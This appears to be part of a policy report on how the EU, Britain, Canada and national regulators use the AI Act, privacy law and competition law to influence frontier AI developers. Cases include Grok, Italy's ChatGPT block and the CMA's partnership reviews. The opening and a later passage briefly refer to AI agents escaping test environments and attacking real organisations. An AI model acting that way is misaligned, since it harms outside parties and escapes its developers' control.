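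The Act's coverage of the incidents is disputed. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them.

One reply is that the exemption, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the organisations the agents attacked were real. But the developers had intended to test in a closed environment, so a court might not accept that an accident turned the test into real-world testing. A better reply is that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

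The timing of the tests may decide whether the exemption applies. A company can hardly say that a test came before the model's release or use if the model was already on sale in Europe or staff were already using it for ordinary work. The case for exemption is much stronger if nobody had yet used the model outside a laboratory. A ruling for the companies would leave a serious gap in regulation, because an agent can harm outsiders before its developer has any customers for it.

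### The Grok image case and the speed of enforcement

Regulators faced an earlier and simpler test with image generators. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, its built-in chatbot made by xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Much of this was clearly harmful, and in many countries it was illegal.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and lets the regulator ask a court to block a service. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, because its powers over AI models had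 not yet taken effect. Privacy regulators also started inquiries.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. All three restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised further safeguards.

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. It also stopped Grok on X from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.

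The main changes came nine days after Ofcom's first contact, before either regulator had made any finding. It is impossible to say which government prompted them, because the Asian blocks, the British investigation and an inquiry by California's attorney general all came within a few days of one another, and the company also faced a public scandal. But Indonesia and Malaysia, whose markets are small for an AI company, acted faster than the EU.

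The case is easy in other respects. X could add a filter to one feature at little cost, and anyone could check the result by trying it. Biological risks are harder to regulate because outsiders cannot see whether a company has tested a model for them properly, and a regulator would have to block the model before anyone had been harmed.

### Products withheld from Europe

If a government threatens to close its market, developers can threaten to withhold their products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, not the AI Act. It still planned to offer the models in Britain, whose privacy law was almost the same.

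Meta carried out the threat that September, when it released Llama 3.2. The licence for the multimodal versions excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Llama 4's licence had the same exclusion in April 2025. Apple also withheld Apple Intelligence from European phones, citing EU competition rules for digital platforms, but released it there in the spring of 2025, about five months after the American launch.

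Meta was giving its Llama models away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access, and if only one of them left Europe, it would lose its customers there to the other. Their signatures on the Code suggest that they prefer to stay. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work, which would be a smaller loss for users than a withdrawal.

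A delay of that length hurts Europe less than a permanent absence would, but politicians may still find it embarrassing. Companies can use that embarrassment to weaken the rules without leaving the market. Europe amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, after industry had long complained that the law would slow innovation, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the planned date. The Commission may find it harder to use them against American companies, since President Trump threatened substantial tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026.

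### Whether European rules change models elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for companies worldwide without a treaty. In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, she named five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move to another jurisdiction, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, making a separate version for each market must be impractical or too expensive for the company.

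AI models meet the first condition and, for the reason given above, the fourth. The Commission's capacity is doubtful, and the strictness of the rules depends partly on limits that developers choose. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth condition.

CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train different models for different jurisdictions, because training one above the EU threshold costs so much. That seems right, but a developer can cheaply vary many other things by jurisdiction, such as a model's release date, its filters and whether the licence excludes Europeans. X did some of this in the Grok case, applying one restriction everywhere and another only where the law required it.

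Alex Engler of Brookings argued in 2022 that the AI Act would have a limited Brussels effect. He expected a strong influence on AI built into international platforms and traded products, and much less on software that companies adapt to local customers. He wrote before lawmakers had settled the rules for general-purpose models, but his distinction also helps with the separate safety terms:

- *Security standards* should spread most easily. A thief who steals the model in California has the same model that Europeans use, so a developer cannot protect only the European version.
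- *Evaluation* spreads if the developer acts on what it finds. A test that uncovers a dangerous ability uncovers it for every country, but the company could add the safeguard only in Europe.
- *Incident reports* go to European authorities, and the Act requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. Other governments benefit only if the company reports to them too or the Commission can warn them.
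- *Delayed release* need not spread at all, because a company can launch in America on the original date.

So European law is most likely to improve safety elsewhere through work that a developer does once for the whole model. It is much less likely to stop a dangerous release in another country.

### Models that never reach the market

The argument assumes that developers want to sell their most capable models. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The Commission cannot threaten to take a model off the market if it was never sold there, yet such a model could still escape or be stolen, and it could speed up the development of its successors.

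The EU might still have authority over a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025) argues this in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union, and a model usually becomes part of such a system because it needs tools and permissions to be useful inside a company. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, treats a company's own model as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system that is in service. On this reading, the exemption for scientific research does not apply to a model that helps to develop the company's next commercial product, because the exemption covers only models made and used solely for science.

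The weak point is geography, because a system that engineers use only in San Francisco is not in service in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the company shares the system's output with staff in Europe, but a company could presumably avoid this by keeping the output away from its European offices. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats the question as open, and only the Court of Justice can settle it.

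Even if the Act applies, its remedies are poorly suited to the problem. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw "the model", which appears to mean the model causing concern, not the older models that earn the company money in Europe. The Commission could still fine the company, because fines depend on worldwide turnover. For stronger leverage, the EU would need a law that made the sale of any model conditional on how the developer tests and secures the models it keeps in-house. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it has the advantage that the companies are on its territory.

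A developer would have reason to take such a condition seriously. Internal models bring in no subscription revenue, and Anthropic must fund hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments from its sales. But if AI-assisted research became much more valuable than current sales, the company might accept losing the European market for a year or two, and the leverage would be gone when the risk was greatest.

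### Britain and Canada without a general AI law

Neither the United Kingdom nor Canada has a general AI statute in force. The British government promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", a pledge repeated in its *Government response on cyber security for AI*, but has not made them law. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

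Both can use other laws when AI causes a harm those laws already cover, as Ofcom did with Grok, but neither has an equivalent of the Commission's power to demand a frontier model for evaluation. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter said that Britain's AISI had recruited world-class testers without any regulation to enforce, and urged the Commission, which has too few testers, to copy its hiring methods.

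Size limits what Britain or Canada could demand alone. Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population and Canada less than a tenth, so a developer might well leave either market to avoid an expensive rule, though it would be unlikely to leave over one that added little expense. Either parliament could require companies to send its own authorities the incident reports and model reports that they already prepare for the EU. This would add almost no expense for developers, though it would create some risk of a leak, and the government would no longer depend on their goodwill to see the reports.

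## Data protection enforcement

European privacy regulators began to change AI products in 2023, three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against developers. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its drafters did not have chatbots in mind, but it covers nearly everything a company does with information about identifiable people, and developers train their models on web pages full of such information.

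### The legal basis for training

A company must have a legal basis before it uses personal data. Developers cannot ask everyone whose name appears on the web for consent, and they can rely on a contract only with their own users. Many therefore rely on "legitimate interests", which let a company use data without consent if it passes a three-step test.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection regulators, explained how this test applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. The company needs a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot that helps users. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. The rights and interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh the company's interest. For this last step, EDPB (2024) told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect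 a company to use their data this way, and added that a mention in a privacy policy does not necessarily create that expectation.

When a company relies on legitimate interests to use people's data, they can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Honoring an objection is hard after training, because a model does not store a person's posts as a separate record that engineers can remove. The chance to object before training starts is therefore important.

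A regulator can order a company to stop using data or to erase it. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's limit on fines for model developers is 3%.

### Why Ireland is usually in charge

Under the EU's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the company's cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads theirs. Other regulators can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. In 2021 the EDPB made Ireland increase a fine on WhatsApp, which ended up at €225 million.

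Most EU governments therefore have no national regulator that can make the final decision against a large American developer. A regulator outside Ireland can still act alone in an emergency, but for no more than three months.

Critics have long complained that Ireland is slow to enforce data protection law. The campaign group noyb claimed that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on big companies, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication. Companies were appealing against billions of euros of these fines, so the figure does not show that the regulator was unwilling to collect them. But a developer that expects years of litigation has less reason to fear a fine.

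### Italy's block of ChatGPT

OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national regulator there could act against it. On 20 March 2023, a fault briefly showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about that training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately.

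The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante listed nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. The seven included a public notice about training data, tools for people to object and to correct or erase false information about themselves, a new legal basis for training on users' conversations, and a page asking users their age. OpenAI also had to pay for an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by the end of May.

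ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had published the notice, added opt-out forms and started asking for a date of birth at sign-up. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of the changes throughout Europe. Some of the new information also reached users outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

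Italy's action against OpenAI is one of the clearest cases of a single middle power changing a frontier developer's product. But the changes cost OpenAI little, and the company had reason to fear that other European regulators would copy Italy. The same method worked less well on DeepSeek, which told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block, but it had little leverage over a company that showed no interest in staying.

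### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after the service returned. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that in December 2024 the regulator announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign. Among other things, it accused OpenAI of training models without first identifying a legal basis, not reporting the March 2023 leak to it, and not carrying out the campaign it had ordered in April 2023.

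OpenAI met the conditions that the Garante had set for lifting the block, but the campaign behind the last charge was due two weeks after service resumed, when the Garante had already given up its strongest means of pressure. Governments should therefore restore access only after the developer has met the safety terms that can be met beforehand.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI because the wrong regulator had made it. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it decided on the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The judge disagreed, because under EDPB guidance a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already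 a final decision. Regulators in other countries had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Three years after the block, Italy had no fine in force from its investigation, although the changes of April 2023 had taken less than a month. A developer can also change its regulator during a case by opening an office. OpenAI probably did not found its Irish company to escape the Italian case, since it did so six days before the Garante's first order.

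### X and Meta in Ireland

Ireland had some influence on AI products before it went to court. Google excluded the EU when it extended its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023. It postponed a planned European launch in June after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google had provided too little information. Bard launched in the EU in July with more explanation and more user controls. The regulator has since said that its work includes talks with developers before they launch models in the EU. These talks can delay a release, but only in Europe and only over the use of personal data.

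In May 2024, X began to use Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court for an urgent order, under a power it had never used before. *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) records that X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made the commitment permanent and the case ended. The judge had remarked that X seemed to accept that safeguards were necessary, but introduced them only months after it began using the data, and not for all users at once.

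X gave way within days of the court application, but three months after the training had started. The agreement covered a fixed set of posts and did not require X to withdraw Grok. It left open whether the training was lawful, and in April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of European posts for Grok. Breaches like this are harder to spot than the sexualised images Grok later produced, because outsiders cannot easily tell which posts a company has used.

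Meta had planned to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024. After noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries and the Irish regulator intervened, Meta paused the plan on 14 June. A month later, it decided to withhold its multimodal models from the EU. In Britain, where the privacy regulator had also asked for a pause, Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with the training and offer a simpler objection form.

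The pause lasted much longer in the EU. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on adults' public posts, and began on 27 May, more than eleven months after the pause started. By then it had given users longer notice, made it easier to object, and told the Irish regulator that it would remove some identifying details and filter the model's output.

A German consumer group sought a last-minute injunction to stop Meta's AI training, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the application on 23 May 2025 after a summary review. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve the same result as effectively by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. The decision did not bind other courts, but it made legitimate interests look like a much safer legal basis for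 training.

Meta released new Llama models during the pause. The regulators had delayed the company's use of one source of data but had not stopped it from training models.

### When a regulator can order a developer to delete a model

On the day the X case ended, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, including what happens to a model if its developer had no right to use the data. The EDPB answered in December 2024 that this depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using the model.

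If the model still contains personal data and its developer runs it, regulators have to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the current use unlawful too. If another company runs the model, regulators should ask whether that company checked how the developer obtained the data. Regulators could therefore question a bank that buys access to a model, particularly if a regulator or court has already ruled against the developer. The developer could lose customers as a result, even if it never pays a fine.

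If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, so that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model unless the operator collects new personal data. Regulators can still punish the original breach. Developers have an incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, and the EDPB warned regulators not to accept such claims without checking them.

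The EDPB also said that a regulator can respond to unlawful training by fining the company, restricting the use of the data or ordering the company to erase part of it. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

Deletion could cost a developer far more than a fine. Using the earlier assumptions about Anthropic's revenue in 2026, the largest GDPR fine it could face in 2027 would be at least:

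*4% × $45.6 billion = $1.8 billion*

The maximum fine is about ten days' revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the company had to delete all its current models and took three months to train replacements, it would lose about $17 billion in sales, have to pay for the training, and lose any customers who did not return. Actual fines, such as OpenAI's €15 million, are also far below the maximum.

However, the comparison assumes that the company deletes the models everywhere. If it refused and Europe could only block sales there, three months of lost sales would cost it about $1.4 billion, based on the earlier guess about the EU's share, which is less than the maximum fine. Proportionality is another obstacle, because a court would hesitate to destroy a model that millions of Europeans use if the developer could fix the problem with filters. The best-known precedents are American and much smaller.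 In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

### Why ministers cannot trade these powers for safety terms

The GDPR requires national regulators to be completely independent and forbids them to take instructions. An Irish minister could not promise OpenAI a lenient decision in return for early access to its models, because the Data Protection Commission would be free to ignore the promise. A ministry therefore fails one of the five tests, control of the asset. Governments appoint the commissioners and set their budgets, but these are slow and clumsy ways to influence a particular case.

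A data protection regulator can bargain with developers independently, as Italy's Garante did when it set nine conditions for lifting its block on ChatGPT. A minister who wants a developer to build a data centre cannot call off the regulator's threats. But the regulator may only pursue the purposes of data protection law. If it refused to lift a block on ChatGPT until OpenAI tested whether the model could help users make biological weapons, OpenAI would have a strong case for getting that demand struck out.

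Some of the measures regulators have obtained help with safety. Age checks can keep young children away from a chatbot that might harm them, though a page that only asks for a date of birth is easy to get past. The duty to report data breaches resembles an incident-reporting term, but applies only when personal data is involved. Italy demanded transparency about how people's data was used, not about what the model could do. Opt-out forms and a different legal basis for processing data do not prevent a cyberattack or a model's escape from a test environment.

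The law could reach further in two ways. The EDPB said that regulators may consider a developer's controls against deepfakes, phishing and manipulative AI agents when they weigh its interests against people's rights. A developer with poor safeguards against misuse might therefore lose its legal basis. If a model contains personal data, the duty to keep that data secure should also cover the model's weights, so the developer might have to report their theft. This second point is an inference from the opinion, and a developer could contest it by claiming that the model is anonymous.

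Other middle powers have their own privacy laws. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had, from the start, collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent, according to PPC Land. Such findings put pressure on a company to change its data practices, but they do not give a Canadian minister anything to offer in exchange for a safety commitment.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are changing the law that regulators apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. The AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026. The member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October, but Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. The two must then negotiate a common text.

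The member states want a new GDPR article confirming that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Developers often do this already, and the article would settle a legal dispute about it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Because the article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, the balancing test would presumably still apply. The member states also want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

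Supporters argue that clearer rules would reduce costs and help European companies compete. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they expect the package to save €5 billion by 2029, though that figure covers much more than AI training. Former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi has argued that the GDPR makes data about 20% more expensive for European firms than for American ones.

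*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics see the new article as a blanket permission. Noyb founder Max Schrems warns in *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (The Irish Times, 2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. A right to object is also of limited use to people who do not know that a developer has their data.

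The article would weaken the threat of deletion, because a regulator would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for training. Developers would gain legal certainty, and the reported position includes no safety condition in return. Legislators could add one, for example by limiting the new article to developers that meet the AI Act's duties on testing and incident reports. Developers would probably not concede much for the article, since they already train on this data and the Cologne court has let one of them continue.

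## Competition law and AI partnerships

Frontier AI developers get much of their money and chips from a few larger companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in developers, rent them computing capacity and sell their models to business customers. Competition authorities can review some of these partnerships and block those that would harm competition, but the law leaves governments very little room to trade approval of a deal for safety terms.

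### Why developers depend on partners

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which a young company can rarely pay for from its own sales. A cloud company can supply both the money and the chips in one deal. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in all, and for years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips and offer its models on Amazon's cloud platform.

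A supplier can gain influence over an AI developer without owning most of the company. If the developer can't get chips elsewhere, the supplier can threaten to withhold them or insist on a say in whom the developer works with. Developers have spread their orders across more suppliers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% but gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.

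### When a partnership counts as a merger

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control and is large enough. The CMA normally has four months to start an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the important facts come out.

The law recognises three levels of control. A company with most of the votes in another has legal control of it. A company that can determine another's commercial policy without a majority has "de facto control". The lowest level is "material influence", where a company can significantly affect another's policy, for example through a board seat, a veto or a contract that leaves the other company dependent on it. A move from a lower level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

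When the CMA examined the AI partnerships in 2024, a deal was large enough to review if the target's annual turnover in Britain exceeded £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service there and the deal had increased that share. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million. Parliament also added a test for very large buyers, which can apply even if the target doesn't compete with the buyer.

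### The five British decisions

Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds from the French developer Mistral that would convert into less than 1% of the company. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explained that a contract for computing or distribution could create material influence if it made the developer dependent on the supplier, for example by tying it to that supplier alone. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere and sold its models on several platforms, so the CMA found no material influence and no jurisdiction. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticises this dependency test as vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in AI. But the test also gives companies a fairly clear way to avoid review, which is to use several suppliers and give investors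 no votes.

Only the Inflection case met the conditions for a merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and hired almost all its staff without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats a team and its know-how as a business that another company can acquire, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. The CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, which put the companies' combined share of British chatbot visits above 25%, although Pi added at most five percentage points. It then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

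Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic on important business questions and to hear of any takeover bid in time to make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* leaves open whether this amounted to material influence. Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, so the CMA had no jurisdiction either way.

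The CMA did decide the question of influence in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, published in November 2024, finding that Google, which Alphabet owns, did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held only non-voting shares and had no seat on the board. Its consultation rights were similar to those of other investors, and Anthropic's main cloud supplier was Amazon. Anthropic's British turnover was again too low to meet the turnover test.

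That part of the reasoning no longer applies to Anthropic. By the earlier estimate, its foreign revenue was $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Britain accounted for only 3% of that, Anthropic earned about $170 million there in three months, more than the new threshold for a full year. A new deal that gave an investor material influence would therefore probably be large enough to review.

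The OpenAI inquiry took longest. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and within days he was back and most of the board had been replaced. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it, but the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that it had not. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. OpenAI had found other investors and, from January 2025, could buy some of its computing elsewhere. Microsoft therefore had a high degree of material influence, as it had since 2019, but not control, so no new merger had taken place. It was too late to review the one from 2019.

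### Influence that comes before the turnover

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had faced the same difficulty. According to its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft gained "material competitive influence" over OpenAI by 2021 at the latest, which counts as a merger under German law. But for a merger to be reviewed, the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. Since the authority found no sign that Microsoft's influence had increased after that, it could not review the partnership.

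In the Inflection case, seven EU countries asked the European Commission to review Microsoft's deal. The Commission dropped the matter after the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries cannot refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, then examined the deal. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) concludes that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a takeover. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, enough to meet the German threshold for a deal's value, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction.

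An investor can gain influence while a developer is too small for merger law to apply, and keep it after the developer grows. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, has suggested lowering the German merger threshold to €300 million and counting a target's likely future business in the country, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. Counting future business would address the problem more directly than lowering the threshold, but companies would find it harder to predict which deals they had to report.

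### Rules on how powerful companies behave

Authorities can also regulate a company's conduct when there is no merger. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines, messaging apps, operating systems and cloud platforms. Gatekeepers must not unfairly favour their own products, for instance, and must let competitors connect to some of their services. AI models are not on the Act's list of services, so to bring OpenAI or Anthropic under it, the Commission would have to classify a chatbot as a listed service, such as a search engine or a virtual assistant. The US government objects to the Act as an attack on American companies.

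The Act affects AI mainly through the older technology companies. In November 2025 the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeeper services. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI assistants use the same Android features as its own assistant, Gemini.

Britain's equivalent has applied since January 2025. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there, and then set rules for its conduct. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in search, covering the AI-written answers in its results but not the Gemini assistant. Later that month it gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms.

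To qualify, a company needs a global turnover above £25 billion or a British turnover above £1 billion. Anthropic took in $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, so it should pass the size test by the end of the year. It would be much harder to show that its market power is entrenched, since the leading models change every few months and customers can switch between them.

The clearest use of competition law on AI so far concerns WhatsApp and relies on the older ban on abusing a dominant position. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed its terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change while it investigated, and Meta let rival assistants continue to serve Italian phone numbers. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. Ribera (2026),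 in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, names ChatGPT and Perplexity among the assistants people had used through WhatsApp.

Meta then offered to let its rivals back in for a fee. The Commission judged the fee too high and, on 9 June 2026, ordered Meta to restore free access. According to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it. Chan also reports that Meta said it would appeal. The full decision, which the Commission published in October, also rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

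The order gave OpenAI free access to an important channel for reaching European consumers. A government that controlled such a channel could have asked for incident reports or early access to models in return. The Commission asked for nothing because the order was meant to protect competition, and OpenAI was one of the companies it protected.

### Why safety terms rarely fit

Competition powers do well on some of the five tests. Approval can be worth billions to a cloud company, and a government loses little if an authority blocks a foreign deal. But competition powers mostly fail the test of lawful linkage, because a remedy has to address the harm to competition. If a merger would leave customers with too few suppliers, the CMA could block it or require the companies to keep supplying their rivals. It could not require them to test whether their models help with biological weapons, and neither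 could a data protection regulator.

Competition authorities have limited scope to act on safety where companies compete on it. They protect competition on quality as well as price, so they could object if a company bought a rival that customers chose for its safer models. They would need evidence that customers cared about safety, and even then the remedy would keep the rival independent without setting a safety standard for either company.

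The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a better instrument. It lets them review deals that give an investor influence over a company that supplies British customers, and attach conditions to protect national security. They could plausibly require strict security for a model's weights if the investor had ties to a hostile state. But the conditions must address a risk that the deal creates, so ministers would struggle to use Amazon's purchase of more Anthropic shares to demand a general right to test Claude.

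### What the inquiries achieved indirectly

Competition reviews can delay a deal, and companies sometimes make concessions to end the uncertainty. The British inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI lasted around 14 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025). But Microsoft had already invested most of the money, and OpenAI kept releasing models throughout. The two companies loosened their exclusive computing contract during the inquiry, which reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. The inquiry may have encouraged this, but OpenAI's growing need for chips would be enough to explain it.

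The power to demand documents proved more useful. The CMA learned of a side letter setting out Google's rights over Anthropic only because it was investigating Amazon, about 18 months after Google and Anthropic had signed the first version. OpenAI initially denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, but the CMA then found internal documents showing how Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder. A British safety agency that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot check a developer's claims this way. However, the CMA may demand only what it needs for its own work, and the law restricts what it can pass on to other public bodies. The CMA also removed many of the most informative details from its published decisions at the companies' request.

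Merger control could also protect the structures that some developers set up to restrain themselves. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put the organisation's mission before profit, but it reversed its most important decision within days while the largest investor was offering to hire the staff. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, and the CMA checked whether any of them had worked for Google. If an investor tried to take control of such a company, an authority could block the deal to protect competition, which would also preserve the board's independence.

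### Whether more competition makes AI less safe

One objection is that successful enforcement may lead developers to test their models less. A developer with a long lead can spend months testing a model, while one with close rivals has less time. If authorities keep more developers in the market and open new channels such as WhatsApp to them, they may speed up the race and leave every developer less time to test. On this view, a safety-minded government should tolerate some market concentration.

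The objection is strong against measures that help more companies reach the frontier. It is weaker against reviews of partnerships, because these deals supply the money and chips that make the race so fast. If an authority had blocked Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, OpenAI would probably have trained its next models more slowly, unless another investor had provided the money. A single dominant developer might also use its lead for something other than testing, and governments would have no rival to turn to if it refused their terms.

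Competition law can hinder safety more directly. If rival developers agree to postpone releases until they finish certain tests, they may break the ban on agreements that restrict competition. An authority could help by explaining in advance which agreements it would accept. The CMA has done this for environmental agreements since 2023. Similar guidance for AI safety would cost the government little, but it would help only developers who already wanted to cooperate.

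### The government's steer towards growth

British ministers cannot tell the CMA how to decide a case, but they appoint its chair and issue a "strategic steer" that it is expected to follow in setting priorities. In January 2025 they replaced the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth. His interim successor was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The government published a draft steer in February and the final version in May, asking the CMA to support growth and investment and to intervene proportionately and predictably.

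The CMA closed the OpenAI case on 5 March, six weeks after the change of chair and a day after it formally opened the merger inquiry. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected political pressure had influenced the result. The evidence for this is weak. The one-day inquiry followed more than a year of preliminary work, the CMA had closed the other four cases before Bokkerink left, and German regulators had also found they could not review the OpenAI partnership.

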